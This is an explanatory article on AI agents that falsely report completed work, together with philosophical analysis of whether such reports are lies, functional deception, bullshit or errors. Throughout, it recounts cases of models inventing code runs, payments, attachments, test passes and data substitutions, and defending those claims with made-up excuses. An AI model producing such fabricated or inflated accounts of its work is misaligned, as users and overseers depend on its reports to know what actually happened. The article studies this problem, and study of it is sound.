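# False reports of completed work by AI agents: lying, functional deception or indifference to truth

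## What a fabricated report of completed work is

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes tell users that they have run a program, opened a file or finished a task when they have not. A *fabricated action report* is a model's claim to have done something that its own record shows it did not do. "Fabricated" here means only that the act never took place, and leaves open whether the model lied, deceived in some weaker sense, wrote without regard to the truth or malfunctioned. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about which of these descriptions is right, and their answers lead to different views of who is to blame and what would stop the behaviour.

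In April 2025, Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, published an early collection of examples in *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model*, by Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues. The researchers tested a version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tool for running code. They first questioned it themselves, then used a second language model, the "investigator", to try to draw out claims of actions o3 could not have taken. Together, these methods produced more than a thousand conversations, which the team sorted with automated classifiers and its own transcript-reading software. In 71 of the conversations, o3 claimed to have run code on its own laptop, "outside of ChatGPT", and to have copied the numbers into its answer. The team also counted 352 instances in which o3 made up detailed justifications for code it had supposedly run.

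In one exchange, a user asked o3 for a random prime number and then asked how it had checked the number it gave. o3 cited overwhelming statistical evidence. When the user pressed further, it claimed to have tested the number with SymPy, a Python mathematics package, and displayed the program's output and timings. The number was divisible by 3. When the user pointed this out, o3 blamed a typing mistake and then a clipboard glitch. It maintained that it had generated a real prime but had lost it when it closed the interpreter.

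The investigator was looking for misbehaviour, so 71 in roughly a thousand conversations is not the rate at which ordinary users would have met the laptop story. The tests do show that the behaviour is easy to produce, persists under questioning and is not unique to o3. The team found similar claims from OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, and fewer from the company's GPT models. The released version of o3 can browse the web and run Python, according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, so a claim to have run code may now be true. False reports still occur, and tools have made them harder to spot because the user can no longer dismiss the claim as impossible.

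### Agents and the records they leave

A language model with tools can work as an *agent*, carrying out a task in steps instead of answering at once. At each step it may issue a *tool call*, a request to outside software to run a command, open a file or click a button. The software's reply is added to the text the model reads before its next step. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as a loop of reasoning, calling a tool and observing the result, which repeats until the agent finishes or reaches a limit. The *transcript* is the full record of the agent's tool calls, their results and its messages. The *final report* is the last of those messages, in which the agent tells the user what it did.

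The agent writes its final report, while the surrounding software logs each tool call as it happens. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) uses this difference to study 5,851 recorded sessions in which real developers worked with coding agents. On average, a final report referred to about one action in eleven. A second language model, asked to reconstruct the log from the report alone, recovered roughly a fifth of it. Most of the omissions are harmless, since nobody wants a list of every file an agent opened. But a developer who stepped away during the work depends heavily on what the report does mention.

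Many current models also write a *chain of thought*, reasoning text that comes before the answer. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card*, such models learn through training to refine this reasoning, try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. The user may see only a summary of the chain of thought, or none of it. The Transluce team pointed out that OpenAI's o-series models don't have access to it in later turns either, because it is removed from the text they read. When the user asked o3 how it had checked its prime, the model had to reply without the reasoning that had produced the number. This may partly explain the clipboard story.

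This training is largely *reinforcement learning*. The model makes many attempts at a task, a *grader* scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make what it did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a person or a program, including another language model. A grader that checks only the final answer cannot tell whether the model did the work or guessed well.

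### How it differs from a factual hallucination

*Hallucination* is the common name for a false statement that a model produces fluently and without support, such as a citation to a court case that doesn't exist. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) distinguishes hallucination from what it calls overclaiming by what one checks the statement against. One checks a hallucination against knowledge of the world or the model's input, such as a document it was supposed to summarize, and an overclaim against the agent's own tool records, which are already in its context (the text the model can read as it writes).

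*Overclaiming* is reporting more work than the transcript shows, whatever the cause, so identifying it requires no guess about intent. A fabricated action report is its plainest form. Overclaiming also does not depend on whether the task succeeded. An agent that repairs a fault and then falsely says it tested the repair has overclaimed, even if the repair is perfect. Newer models still overclaim. Smyth and colleagues asked twelve models, most of them released in 2026, to review sets of files, and all twelve claimed in at least some runs to have read files they had never opened.

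A person who gives the wrong date for a battle may have read a bad book, but there are far fewer innocent explanations for falsely saying "I posted your letter this morning", because people ordinarily know what they did that morning. Whether this reasoning applies to a language model is one of the main points in dispute. The record of the agent's actions may be in its context without influencing the report.

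Most false reports mix real work with claims that go beyond it, so the distinction is also hard to draw in practice. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, analysed 339 claims from real coding sessions that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Only 13 (3.8%) misreported which actions the agent had taken or when. In 235 (69.3%), the agent overstated its success, often after genuine edits and passing checks. One agent sent off a fix and reported the live service "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result came from the previous version of the software. In a separate random sample of 435 work reports, the researchers found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37.24%).

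So invented actions look like a small part of a common problem. The 3.8% may be too low, though, because it comes from cases in which a user noticed something wrong and objected, and users are much more likely to notice a repair that fails than a test run that never happened.

Comparing a report with its transcript is also difficult. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model judge whether the logs supported the agents' claims, then coded 99 of those claims by hand. The model had accepted 66 of them as supported, while the human coders, using the same logs, accepted 36. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion about how many claims in their sessions were false.

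### Cases from agents with working tools

The travel booking in Baek and colleagues' study shows step by step how a false report developed. The Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes gave agents twelve everyday office and personal tasks to test whether they would leak sensitive data, with a language model playing the user. Nobody was trying to provoke false reports, so the case usefully complements the Transluce tests.

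On the payment page of a booking site, the agent clicked the "Pay" button. The tool returned an instruction to take a snapshot, a fresh reading of the page, to see what had changed. Instead, the agent waited a moment and wrote that it could see a dialog with the text "Payment has been completed". No such dialog appears in any tool output, and the next snapshot still showed the payment form. The agent clicked on something else, waited again without taking a snapshot, and wrote that the reservation details were on the screen. It then created two entries in a real Google Calendar, with flight numbers, a reservation number and the status "confirmed", and told the user that the booking was complete.

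In another run from the same study, an agent had to send a new employee a welcome email with the staff handbook attached. At step 11 it noted in its reasoning that it could not read the file and would not be able to attach it, but at step 13 it sent an email stating that the handbook was attached. In a third run, an agent handling a refund told the customer about the internal risk flags on their account, then recorded in its summary that it had revealed none. This false report of restraint would mislead a supervisor just as badly as a false report of action.

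*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that design experiments, run them and write up the results as scientific papers without human help. The researchers gave each system a made-up classification problem in which a hidden rule determined whether each item was labelled "accept" or "reject", and they secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data. With 30% flipped, even a program that had learned the rule perfectly should agree with only about 70% of the labels, so a much higher reported score probably comes from measuring something else.

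Agent Laboratory exceeded the 70% ceiling in one of its 20 runs, with 71%. The code for that run used only part of the data provided. In another run it made up a dataset, for faster training or prototyping according to the logs. Neither paper disclosed the change. The AI Scientist v2 made similar substitutions in five of its 20 runs. Three of those reported 100% accuracy and a fourth 97.48%, and the papers sometimes omitted the source of the data. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system had peeked at the test data. They attribute the substitutions in The AI Scientist v2 to internal feedback that favours whatever gets high performance quickly.

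NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reported that the agents "fabricated results" when experiments went badly, relaying an account in *Science* of a talk Shah gave in Vancouver. The study documents undisclosed synthetic data and undisclosed selection, which is a narrower finding. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, called the core findings "worth taking seriously" and pointed out that such systems already carry disclaimers that human oversight is needed.

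Only the logs and code revealed these substitutions. Luo and colleagues later had a language model look for methodological flaws in a balanced set of projects from the two systems, including some with flaws they had planted. The model was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary users' accounts of agent failures. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities devoted to AI tools and used a language model to find reports of agents handling a task in a way the user did not expect. The model found 4,367 such posts, containing 6,623 separate failures. The paper classes 679 of these failures (10.3%) as execution misrepresentation, in which an agent misreports the actions it performed. In one case, which the paper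 paraphrases, a user learned that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, though it had reported doing so.

The 10.3% is a share of the failures that people chose to write about, not of tasks, users or posts. Mittal and colleagues state that they did not use Reddit to estimate how common any failure is, and their survey supports that caution. When they showed written scenarios to 73 experienced users, the categories of failure those users had met most often bore no relation to the most common ones on Reddit. The same users rated misreported actions as both serious and hard to notice, which suggests that many are never reported on Reddit.

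### One example in four variants

These cases differ in too many ways to test a definition on, so a simpler example helps. A programmer asks an agent to run a project's test suite, a set of 42 small programs that each check one part of the software. The agent's final report reads, "All 42 tests pass." Across versions of this example, the report stays the same and only the events before it change.

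| Variant | What the transcript contains |
|---|---|
| A | The agent calls the test tool, and the tool returns an error. |
| B | The agent calls the test tool, and the tool returns "ok" with no results. |
| C | The agent never calls the test tool. |
| D | The chain of thought states that the tests cannot be run and that the agent will say they passed. |

The software may work correctly in all four variants, in which case the sentence "All 42 tests pass" would be true by luck. But the programmer asked for a test run and will read the sentence as the result of one. In A, C and D the transcript shows that no successful run took place, so the report is a fabricated action report. B is less clear because the agent did make the call and the tests may have run. Still, nothing that came back supports the number 42 or the word "pass", so the agent overclaimed, though a charitable reader might call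 it a careless reading of "ok".

Documented cases closely resemble each variant. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark that puts tool-using agents under pressure, includes a case like A. Asked to clean up a Gmail account, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota, deleted nothing and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. Yang and colleagues describe a case close to B, in which a command had filtered a code checker's output down to the line "Checked 236 files" and a note that the checker had applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error. For C, Baek and colleagues report runs in which an agent said a task was complete although it had never made the required tool calls.

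D is the variant most like a human lie. Halstead and Westover describe a related case in a post on OpenAI's o3-mini. They asked the model for the result of a piece of code and insisted that it carry out the algorithm exactly as written. The model claimed to have done so, but its chain of thought showed that it had not. They note that when a model writes no chain of thought, one often cannot tell whether a false claim comes from hallucination, a bias towards pleasing the user or deliberate deception. The email about the handbook is not quite a case of D, because the agent noted the obstacle but never wrote down a plan to hide it.

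Halstead and Westover call what they saw "intentional deception". Mittal and colleagues prefer "misrepresentation", Yang and colleagues write of "unfaithful" reports, and Smyth and colleagues chose a definition that avoids the question of intent. These varied terms reflect four candidate labels for a fabricated report. The report is a *lie* if the agent tells the programmer that the tests passed while believing that they failed or that it never ran them. It is *functional deception* if it misleads the programmer in a way that serves the agent, whatever the agent believes or intends. It is *bullshit*, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, if the agent produces it without caring whether it is true. And it is a *reporting error* if the system that writes the reports has merely given a wrong output, as a broken fuel gauge does when it reads full on an empty tank.

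## The view that the agent lies

Whether an agent lies depends on how lying is defined, which philosophers have debated since at least Augustine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it to be true.

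To lie, a speaker must make a statement, in words or in some agreed code. An unmarried person who wears a wedding ring may deceive people but does not state anything, and neither does someone who stays silent. An agent therefore does not lie merely by leaving a failed test out of its final report. Writing "All 42 tests pass" does meet this condition, because it is a statement.

To lie, a speaker must also address someone they believe to be a person who can understand the statement. The belief can be mistaken, so someone who takes a wax dummy for a person can lie to it. In Baek and colleagues' trials, a language model played the user, but an agent that took it for a human could still have lied to it. Under this requirement, an agent that knows it is reporting to another program cannot lie to it, although some philosophers reject the requirement.

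The *belief condition* requires the speaker to believe that the statement is false. On the majority view, the statement need not actually be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and by bad luck the comrade is there. On the traditional definition, the prisoner lied. Viebahn's *What does it take to tell a lie?* reviews surveys in which most ordinary speakers judge such cases the same way. So an agent could lie about the tests even if every test would have passed.

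Finally, the speaker must intend the addressee to believe the statement. Many philosophers now reject this condition.

### Why intent is in dispute and belief is not

The philosopher Thomas Carson imagines a student whom a dean has caught cheating. The dean has conclusive evidence but, fearing lawsuits, punishes only students who confess. The student knows this and denies having cheated. He isn't trying to make the dean believe him, yet he seems to be lying. Over the past two decades, cases like this have led many philosophers to drop the requirement that a liar intend to deceive.

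In its defense, Ishani Maitra argues that the student only acts as if he were asserting something, and Jennifer Lackey argues that he does mean to be deceptive, in the sense of concealing evidence. Viebahn doubts that either reply fully succeeds. He also cites a survey about a story in which Pinocchio tells the police that a murderer is not in his house, knowing that his growing nose will give the man away. Clear majorities said that Pinocchio was lying and that he did not intend to deceive the police.

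An agent might write "All 42 tests pass" because such sentences scored well in training, without anything that amounts to wanting the programmer to believe it. That agent does not lie if lying requires an intention to deceive, but otherwise it resembles the student, who says the words because of what saying them will bring about.

Few philosophers would drop the belief condition, because it separates lying from being wrong. A leader who says that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and believes it, has not lied if there turn out to be none. But philosophers disagree about how strong the condition should be. Carson thinks it is enough that the speaker does not believe the statement. Seana Shiffrin likewise holds that people lie when they assert, without qualification, a claim they are agnostic about. Under this weaker condition, an agent might be lying if it said the tests ran but had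 no idea whether they had.

### The case that an agent can meet the conditions

Some accounts define belief by what a state does, without reference to neurons or feelings. On a functionalist account, a state is a belief if it responds to evidence and, together with the system's goals, guides behaviour. On a dispositional account, to believe something is to be disposed to act, speak and reason as though it were true. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) uses a closely related account, interpretationism, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if one can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them.

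In a fuller version of variant A, the agent calls the test tool and gets an error about a missing package. It installs the package and calls the tool again, but gets a different error. It tries another command, which also fails, and then writes, "All 42 tests pass." The attempted repairs are hard to explain unless the failure registered in some way, because an agent that took the tests to have run would have had no reason to install anything. It seems to have had the information that the tests had not run, used it to choose its next steps, and then stated the opposite.

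But a simple download program also retries after an error, and nobody calls it a liar if it then prints "complete". Beliefs have much broader effects. Someone who believes a shop is shut will stay at home, warn a friend and turn down a bet that it is open.

Smolin and Wilder tested language models for this kind of breadth, using cases with an unknown yes-or-no answer, such as whether a patient has chronic kidney disease or whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf. They put each case to a model in 16 ways, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put responses in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models did much worse. *The MASK Benchmark*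 (2025), a test of honesty, uses a similar idea of belief and checks whether a model's answers to related questions agree. Larger models' answers agree more often.

Neither study asked models about their own recent actions. But the results make it hard to maintain that a language model is the wrong kind of thing to have beliefs, at least if interpretationists are right about what beliefs are. In *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025), Levinstein and Herrmann argue that attempts to rule out such beliefs in principle are misguided and that the question is empirical. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein answer the objection that a model only predicts text by comparing training to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but led them to track the truth in some domains as a by-product. Training a model to predict text likewise leaves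 open how the model does it, and representing what is true may be one way.

A liar also has to make a statement, and most current definitions of lying require a full assertion. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, collect reasons to think that chatbots assert. Developers arguably train them partly to be informative. Chatbots also switch between apparent assertion and other uses of language, such as asking questions or writing fiction. And they largely behave like people who have asserted something, in that they defend the claim, explain it and withdraw it when someone refutes it. o3's long defence of its prime number, including the excuse of a clipboard glitch, fits this pattern well.

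### Whether a model can assert anything

Tiehen makes the most ambitious argument against machine assertion in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*. A speech act is something one does by speaking, such as asserting, promising or requesting. Tiehen starts from an account in the tradition of the philosophers H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson, on which asserting that it is raining means saying so and intending the hearer to believe it because they recognize that intention. Only a speaker who understands that other people have beliefs and intentions can do this. Psychologists call this understanding a *theory of mind*, and Tiehen takes it to be a theory of causes, for example that beliefs and desires cause actions and that damage causes pain.

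He then argues that language models cannot grasp causes at all. He relies on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who holds that no system can learn causal relations from statistics alone. For example, church records from Murcia in Spain show that the chance of rain on a given day was 71% higher when the town's church had held prayers for rain within the past month. Prayer might bring rain, but the figures fit equally well if droughts lead people to pray and also tend to end in rain. On Pearl's view, a model that learns only statistical patterns cannot tell these explanations apart. If so, Tiehen concludes, it has no theory of mind, cannot form an intention about anybody's beliefs, and cannot assert. It therefore cannot lie, if lying requires assertion.

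The causal step looks weaker for agents than for the chatbots Tiehen discusses. Pearl's limit applies to learning from passive observation, whereas reinforcement learning lets an agent act and adjusts it according to the results. An agent that changes a line of code and sees a test fail has intervened, and interventions provide the kind of evidence that distinguishes causes from correlations. Tiehen must also explain why models do well on tests of theory of mind. He reports a study in which GPT-4 correctly answered 93% of questions about mental states nested six levels deep, against 82% for humans. He proposes that models have learned how words like "belief" go together, without any theory of the states themselves. He also concedes that his conclusion might not follow on rival accounts of assertion, such as the view that an assertion merely expresses the speaker's belief.

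Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, reach the same conclusion with a different argument. Their argument is based on sanctions, although Tiehen describes it as one about intentions. They argue that assertion is a social practice with norms, and that only someone whom others can sanction for breaking those norms takes part in it. As Williams and Bayne explain the argument, sanctioning requires that listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

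Butlin and Viebahn illustrate the last requirement with a thermometer that has a complaint button and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. People can track its reliability and it responds to their judgements, yet it does not assert the temperature, because nothing is at stake for it. They see little reason to think that current chatbots are conscious or care about anything, so a chatbot probably has nothing at stake either. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) similarly argues that people assess what models produce, but the models undertake no commitments. If that is right, models do not lie under Viebahn's definition, which requires the speaker to commit to the statement.

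Almotahari (2025) argues in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* that language models can't make assertions because they lack a kind of respect. A cooperative speaker is disposed to get things right for the listener, and people owe this respect to anyone who shows it to them. Nobody owes it to a language model, he reasons, so models must lack it. Assertion requires the capacity for this respect, which human liars have even though they don't show it.

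Almotahari also presents a good objection to his kind of view. An airport loudspeaker announcement informs passengers in the same way whether an employee or a computer makes it, so calling the computer's version a "quasi-assertion" may be only a verbal distinction. He answers that asserting involves giving one's word, and that learning from a model may be more like reading a clock. A programmer who relies on an agent's test report might not notice the difference, but his answer explains why people feel betrayed by a colleague's false report and not by a stopped clock.

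Other philosophers doubt that models even make statements. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, which models cannot plausibly have. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, also holds that the outputs are literally meaningless, but argues that people treat them as meaningful in a kind of make-believe and can still learn about the world from it. Tiehen, by contrast, grants that a model's sentence has the conventional meaning of its words.

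Perhaps someone else makes the assertion through the agent, as a father might when he sends his young daughter to a shop to ask for flour. Butlin and Viebahn allow that people can use AI systems to make such *proxy assertions*. The obvious candidate here is the company that built the agent. But the company knows nothing about this test run, so it cannot believe that the report is false. It is therefore not lying, even if the assertion is its own.

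All these objections to machine assertion apply equally to every variant. If they are right, neither the agent that plans a false report in D nor the one that misreads "ok" in B is lying, so they cannot explain why D looks so much worse. Williams and Bayne's own proposal can account for the difference. They call what chatbots do *proto-assertion*, a category they reach by considering how the capacity to assert develops. If an agent's report is a borderline assertion, then a false report from an agent that knows better is a borderline lie, and how close it is to a full lie depends mainly on belief. Another response is to define belief and intention so broadly that much simpler systems have them, which leads towards functional deception.

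### When information amounts to belief

In variant A, the error message is in the text that the model reads before writing its report. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) aims to train detectors for "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model believes to be false. Under one of its rules for labelling examples, a model believes something if its context contains clear evidence for it, such as a tool result. The error message would meet this rule. The rule is sensible for building a dataset, and the paper acknowledges how difficult it is to say in general whether a model believes something. But it is too broad as a theory of belief, because someone with an unread letter on their desk has clear evidence of its contents without having any belief about them.

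A model does process its whole context, so the information probably leaves some trace inside the network. Researchers look for such traces with *probes*, simple classifiers trained to detect properties of a sentence, such as whether it is true, from the model's internal activations. Herrmann and Levinstein explain that a successful probe would not show that the model believes anything, because the probe may have detected one of the many other properties that coincide with truth in the test sentences, such as being easy to verify online or being something most Westerners believe. In their experiments, one kind of probe scored above 80% on common facts but fell to between 40 and 60% once they added sentences containing "not", even after some training on other negated sentences.

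A better probe might solve that problem, but even a perfect correlation with truth would not be belief. A tree's rings reliably indicate its age, yet the tree has no beliefs about its age. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore require a belief-like representation to be not only *accurate* but also *coherent*, which means consistent across rewordings and logical combinations of sentences, and *uniform* across subjects. The model must also *use* the representation to produce its answers. To check for use, researchers can alter the representation so that it marks "Paris is in France" as false, then see whether the model's answers change accordingly.

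Herrmann and Levinstein wrote in 2024 that language models' behaviour was too limited to support claims about their beliefs without examining their internals. Agents have weakened that objection because some of their actions can be interpreted, such as installing a package after an error. But this shows only that the error guided the next tool call. The final report may come twenty steps later, and the model may follow the usual pattern of a coding summary, uninfluenced by the error. A person who forgets that the tests failed and later says that they passed is mistaken and not lying. To be lying, the agent must believe, when it writes the report, that the tests did not run or did not pass. Establishing this requires experiments on what the model represents at that point.

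### The definition applied to the four variants

In variant B, the tool returned "ok", and the agent may have taken this to mean that the tests passed. If so, it believed its own report, which was therefore a careless mistake and not a lie, because the belief condition was not met. Shiffrin's weaker test would count the report as a lie only if the agent had recognized that "ok" didn't show whether the tests had passed and claimed 42 passes anyway.

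The belief condition is also the one variant A is most likely to fail. If the agent did nothing after the error except write its report, it may have misread the error message or given it no weight. If it tried several times to fix the error, the case for belief is much stronger, though the doubt about timing remains. Even then, A does not meet the traditional definition of lying, because nothing in the transcript shows an intention to deceive.

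Variant D is the best candidate for a lie. The agent writes that the tests cannot be run and soon afterwards reports that they passed, so it is unlikely to have forgotten. It also uses this fact, since its plan to say that the tests passed makes sense only as a response to their not having run. Hollinsworth and colleagues treat a model's reasoning as part of the context, so their rule would very likely count the report in D as a knowing falsehood. Planning to tell the programmer that the tests passed, in reply to a request for the results, is also close to intending that the programmer believe it. If the agent is aiming only at a high score from a grader, it may lack that intention, and D is then like the case of the cheating student.

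Apart from the dispute over assertion, the main doubt about D is whether the written reasoning produces the report. One could rewrite the plan so that the agent means to admit the failure, then check whether the report changes with it, much as Herrmann and Levinstein would test for use.

Variant C is the hardest case. In A and D, the transcript contains a written sign that something went wrong, which the agent can believe. In C, it contains no entry about the tests, so the agent would have to go through the transcript and conclude that the call is missing to believe that it never ran them. It might do so and still report a test run, which would be a lie if models can assert. It might make an honest error and believe that the tests ran, perhaps because it had planned to run them. Or it might form no belief about whether they ran.

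If the agent has no belief about whether the tests ran, it does not lie under the traditional definition. It does seem to lie under Carson's weaker definition, since it does not believe that the tests passed. But the same reasoning would make a talking doll a liar, since the doll believes nothing it says. Shiffrin's agnostics are different because they have considered the question and know that they don't know the answer. An agent that never considered whether it ran the tests is closer to Frankfurt's bullshitter.

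C also raises a difficulty about what the report asserts. Suppose the agent has read the code and expects every test to pass. It then believes the literal content of "All 42 tests pass" and only implies the false part, that it ran them. Viebahn describes a doctor who knows that a dying woman's son has just been killed. The doctor lies if she tells the woman "He's fine", but misleads without lying if she says that she saw him yesterday and he was fine then. On many definitions, the agent's report would likewise be misleading but not a lie. This defence would fail if the agent had reported "I ran the suite and all 42 tests pass", which states the false part outright.

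If the programmer asks the agent whether it called the test tool and it answers no, the question may have prompted it to check the record for the first time. Similarly, people can usually work out how many windows their house has without having had a belief about the number beforehand. Smolin and Wilder found that models' beliefs change noticeably as they reason, so an honest answer afterwards does not show what the agent believed when it wrote the report.

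## The view that it is functional deception

Much of the dispute about lying concerns whether an agent can believe, intend or assert anything. Biologists faced a similar problem with animals, many of which mislead others without having any opinion about what the others think, so they defined deception by what a signal does and why the animal produces it. Under the same approach, an agent's report is *functional deception* if it misinforms its reader and doing so either benefits the agent or explains why the agent produces such reports. A programmer could then call a false "All 42 tests pass" deceptive without knowing what the agent believed.

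### Deception without belief

Male fireflies of the genus *Photinus* flash as they fly in search of mates. When a female on the ground flashes back, the male comes down to her. Females of another genus, *Photuris*, copy the answering flash and eat the males that respond. A *Photuris* female surely has no beliefs about what the male will think, but her flash misinforms him. *Photuris* females flash this way because those that misled more males ate better and left more offspring.

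In 1986 the psychologist Robert Mitchell proposed a definition of deception that covers such cases, and Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, adapt it to language models. Under this definition, deception occurs when a receiver registers a signal and responds in a way that suits its meaning, but that meaning is untrue in this instance and the sender benefits from the response.

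The definition includes the benefit mainly to distinguish deception from error. Low-ranking capuchin monkeys sometimes give predator alarm calls when there is no predator, which distracts the dominant monkeys and lets the caller get at the food. A capuchin that wrongly thinks it has seen a predator makes the same call, with the same effect on the others, but has only made a mistake.

Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, define deception by *function* rather than by benefit to the deceiver, because people tell white lies that help the listener at some cost to themselves, and white lies are still deceptive. A thing's function is the effect that explains why it exists. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but hearts exist because of the pumping, so only pumping is their function. On this account, something is deceptive if it has the function of misinforming someone,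 or of keeping information from them, and succeeds. The capuchin alarm call exists because it has often enough warned of real predators, so a mistaken call misinforms without having the function of misinforming. Artiga and Paternotte say they found no real case in nature of deception that fails to benefit the deceiver, so they use imagined ones.

"Misinforming" can be defined precisely using a measure from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, which Artiga and Paternotte mention. The information a signal *m* carries about a state of the world *q* is log₂(P(*q*|*m*)/P(*q*)), and a signal misinforms if it raises the probability of something false. Suppose an agent's tests run and pass in 60% of all sessions, and in 95% of the sessions whose report says they did. When such a report follows a failed run, it carries log₂(0.95/0.60), or about 0.66 bits, of misinformation. If the agent instead wrote "All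 42 tests pass" at the end of every session, the two probabilities would be equal and the sentence would carry no information, but a programmer who didn't know of the habit would still believe it.

The philosopher Krstić defended the functional theory in 2023 by arguing that some deceivers send no signal. For example, the sea dragon, a relative of the seahorse, deceives by looking like seaweed. The theory therefore covers more of what AI agents do than any account of lying does. An agent that merely leaves a failed test out of its final report does not lie, but it has deceived the programmer if agents make such omissions because this keeps readers from noticing the problem.

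### Three definitions for AI systems

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than saying what is true. To identify it, they look for a regular pattern of behaviour that tends to create false beliefs, and for evidence that the pattern arises because the system is optimizing for something other than truth, such as winning a game or pleasing users. They do not require the system to have literal beliefs or goals.

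Park and colleagues give an example of an AI system falsely reporting its own activity. Meta built CICERO to play *Diplomacy*, a board game in which players form and break alliances, and tried to train it to be largely honest. During one game, CICERO went offline for ten minutes. When a human player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. They suggest that this answer may have helped CICERO by making it seem human.

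A survey with a similar title, *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), gives a more formal definition. A sender emits a signal, and a receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if three conditions hold:

1. The receiver's action brings the sender an actual or potential gain.
2. The action is a rational response to the receiver's belief.
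3. The receiver's belief does not match the sender's belief.

In the running example, the signal is the final report, the belief is that 42 tests ran and passed, and the action might be releasing the software.

As Chen and colleagues say, this definition avoids attributing intentions to the model. But its third condition refers to what the sender believes, and they add that the receiver's belief may be true. Sartre's prisoner, who accidentally gave away his comrade's hiding place, would satisfy that condition. The definition therefore includes the belief condition from the definition of lying, which is the hardest part of that definition to check in an agent.

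Elsewhere in the survey, they offer three signs of deception that can be identified without access to the sender's beliefs. A deceptive signal becomes more likely the more it benefits the sender, recurs reliably in similar situations, and measurably changes what receivers believe and do. They use these signs to distinguish deception from hallucination. A model that invents a citation and happens to impress a user has benefited by accident. If it does so consistently, and more often when it benefits from doing so, they call it deception.

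OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines deception most simply, as a model's response to the user misrepresenting its internal reasoning or the actions it took. This covers every fabricated action report, and OpenAI gives o3's false claims about its actions as an example. The card also lists two possible causes, which are not part of the definition: deceptive text in the training data and reinforcement learning in which tricking a fallible grader earns a high reward.

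| Definition | Must the sender benefit? | Must there be a pattern? | Does a single honest mistake count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artiga and Paternotte | No | Yes, a history of selection, unless the sender intends to mislead | No |
| Park and colleagues | It must promote some outcome other than truth | Yes | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes, at least potentially | Not under the three conditions, but yes under the three marks | No |
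| OpenAI | No | No | Yes |

Park and colleagues have more trouble excluding honest mistakes that occur regularly. Their survey of deceptive behaviour includes imitation, such as language models repeating the popular misconception that cracking one's knuckles may lead to arthritis. The models do this systematically, because training rewarded matching human text rather than accuracy. But people who repeat the same misconception are mistaken rather than deceptive.

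OpenAI's definition is convenient for measurement because one can often apply it by comparing a response with a log. In a test with broken browsing tools, the company classified 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 11% for gpt-5-thinking, a GPT-5 model that reasons before answering. Yet OpenAI writes in the same system card that earlier models would "hallucinate information" when tools were unreliable. Used this way, "deception" describes a mismatch between the response and what happened without specifying its cause, much as "overclaiming" does. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking applies the label even more broadly, listing "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among deceptive behaviours, though asking a needless question does not obviously misrepresent anything the model did.

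### What a model could gain

The firefly's false signal gets it a meal, but it is less clear what an agent gains when a programmer believes its false report. The answer affects which reports count as deceptive.

One candidate for the benefit is reward in training. An agent working for a customer usually receives no score for its report, but similar reports scored well in training, which made the agent more likely to produce them. Those scores correspond to the meals of the firefly's ancestors. In this sense, the original victim was the grader, who had to believe the report for it to score well. The programmer is later deceived by the kind of report that worked on the grader. Chen and colleagues allow for this, since they accept an evaluation system as a receiver.

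Another is continued selection. Developers keep and build on models that users like and that do well in tests, and Chen and colleagues mention continued usage and positive evaluations as possible gains. But a company chooses between whole models, so it may keep a model that makes false reports because that model writes good code. The false reports would then persist without having contributed to the model's selection, just as the heart's thumping persists without helping to pump blood.

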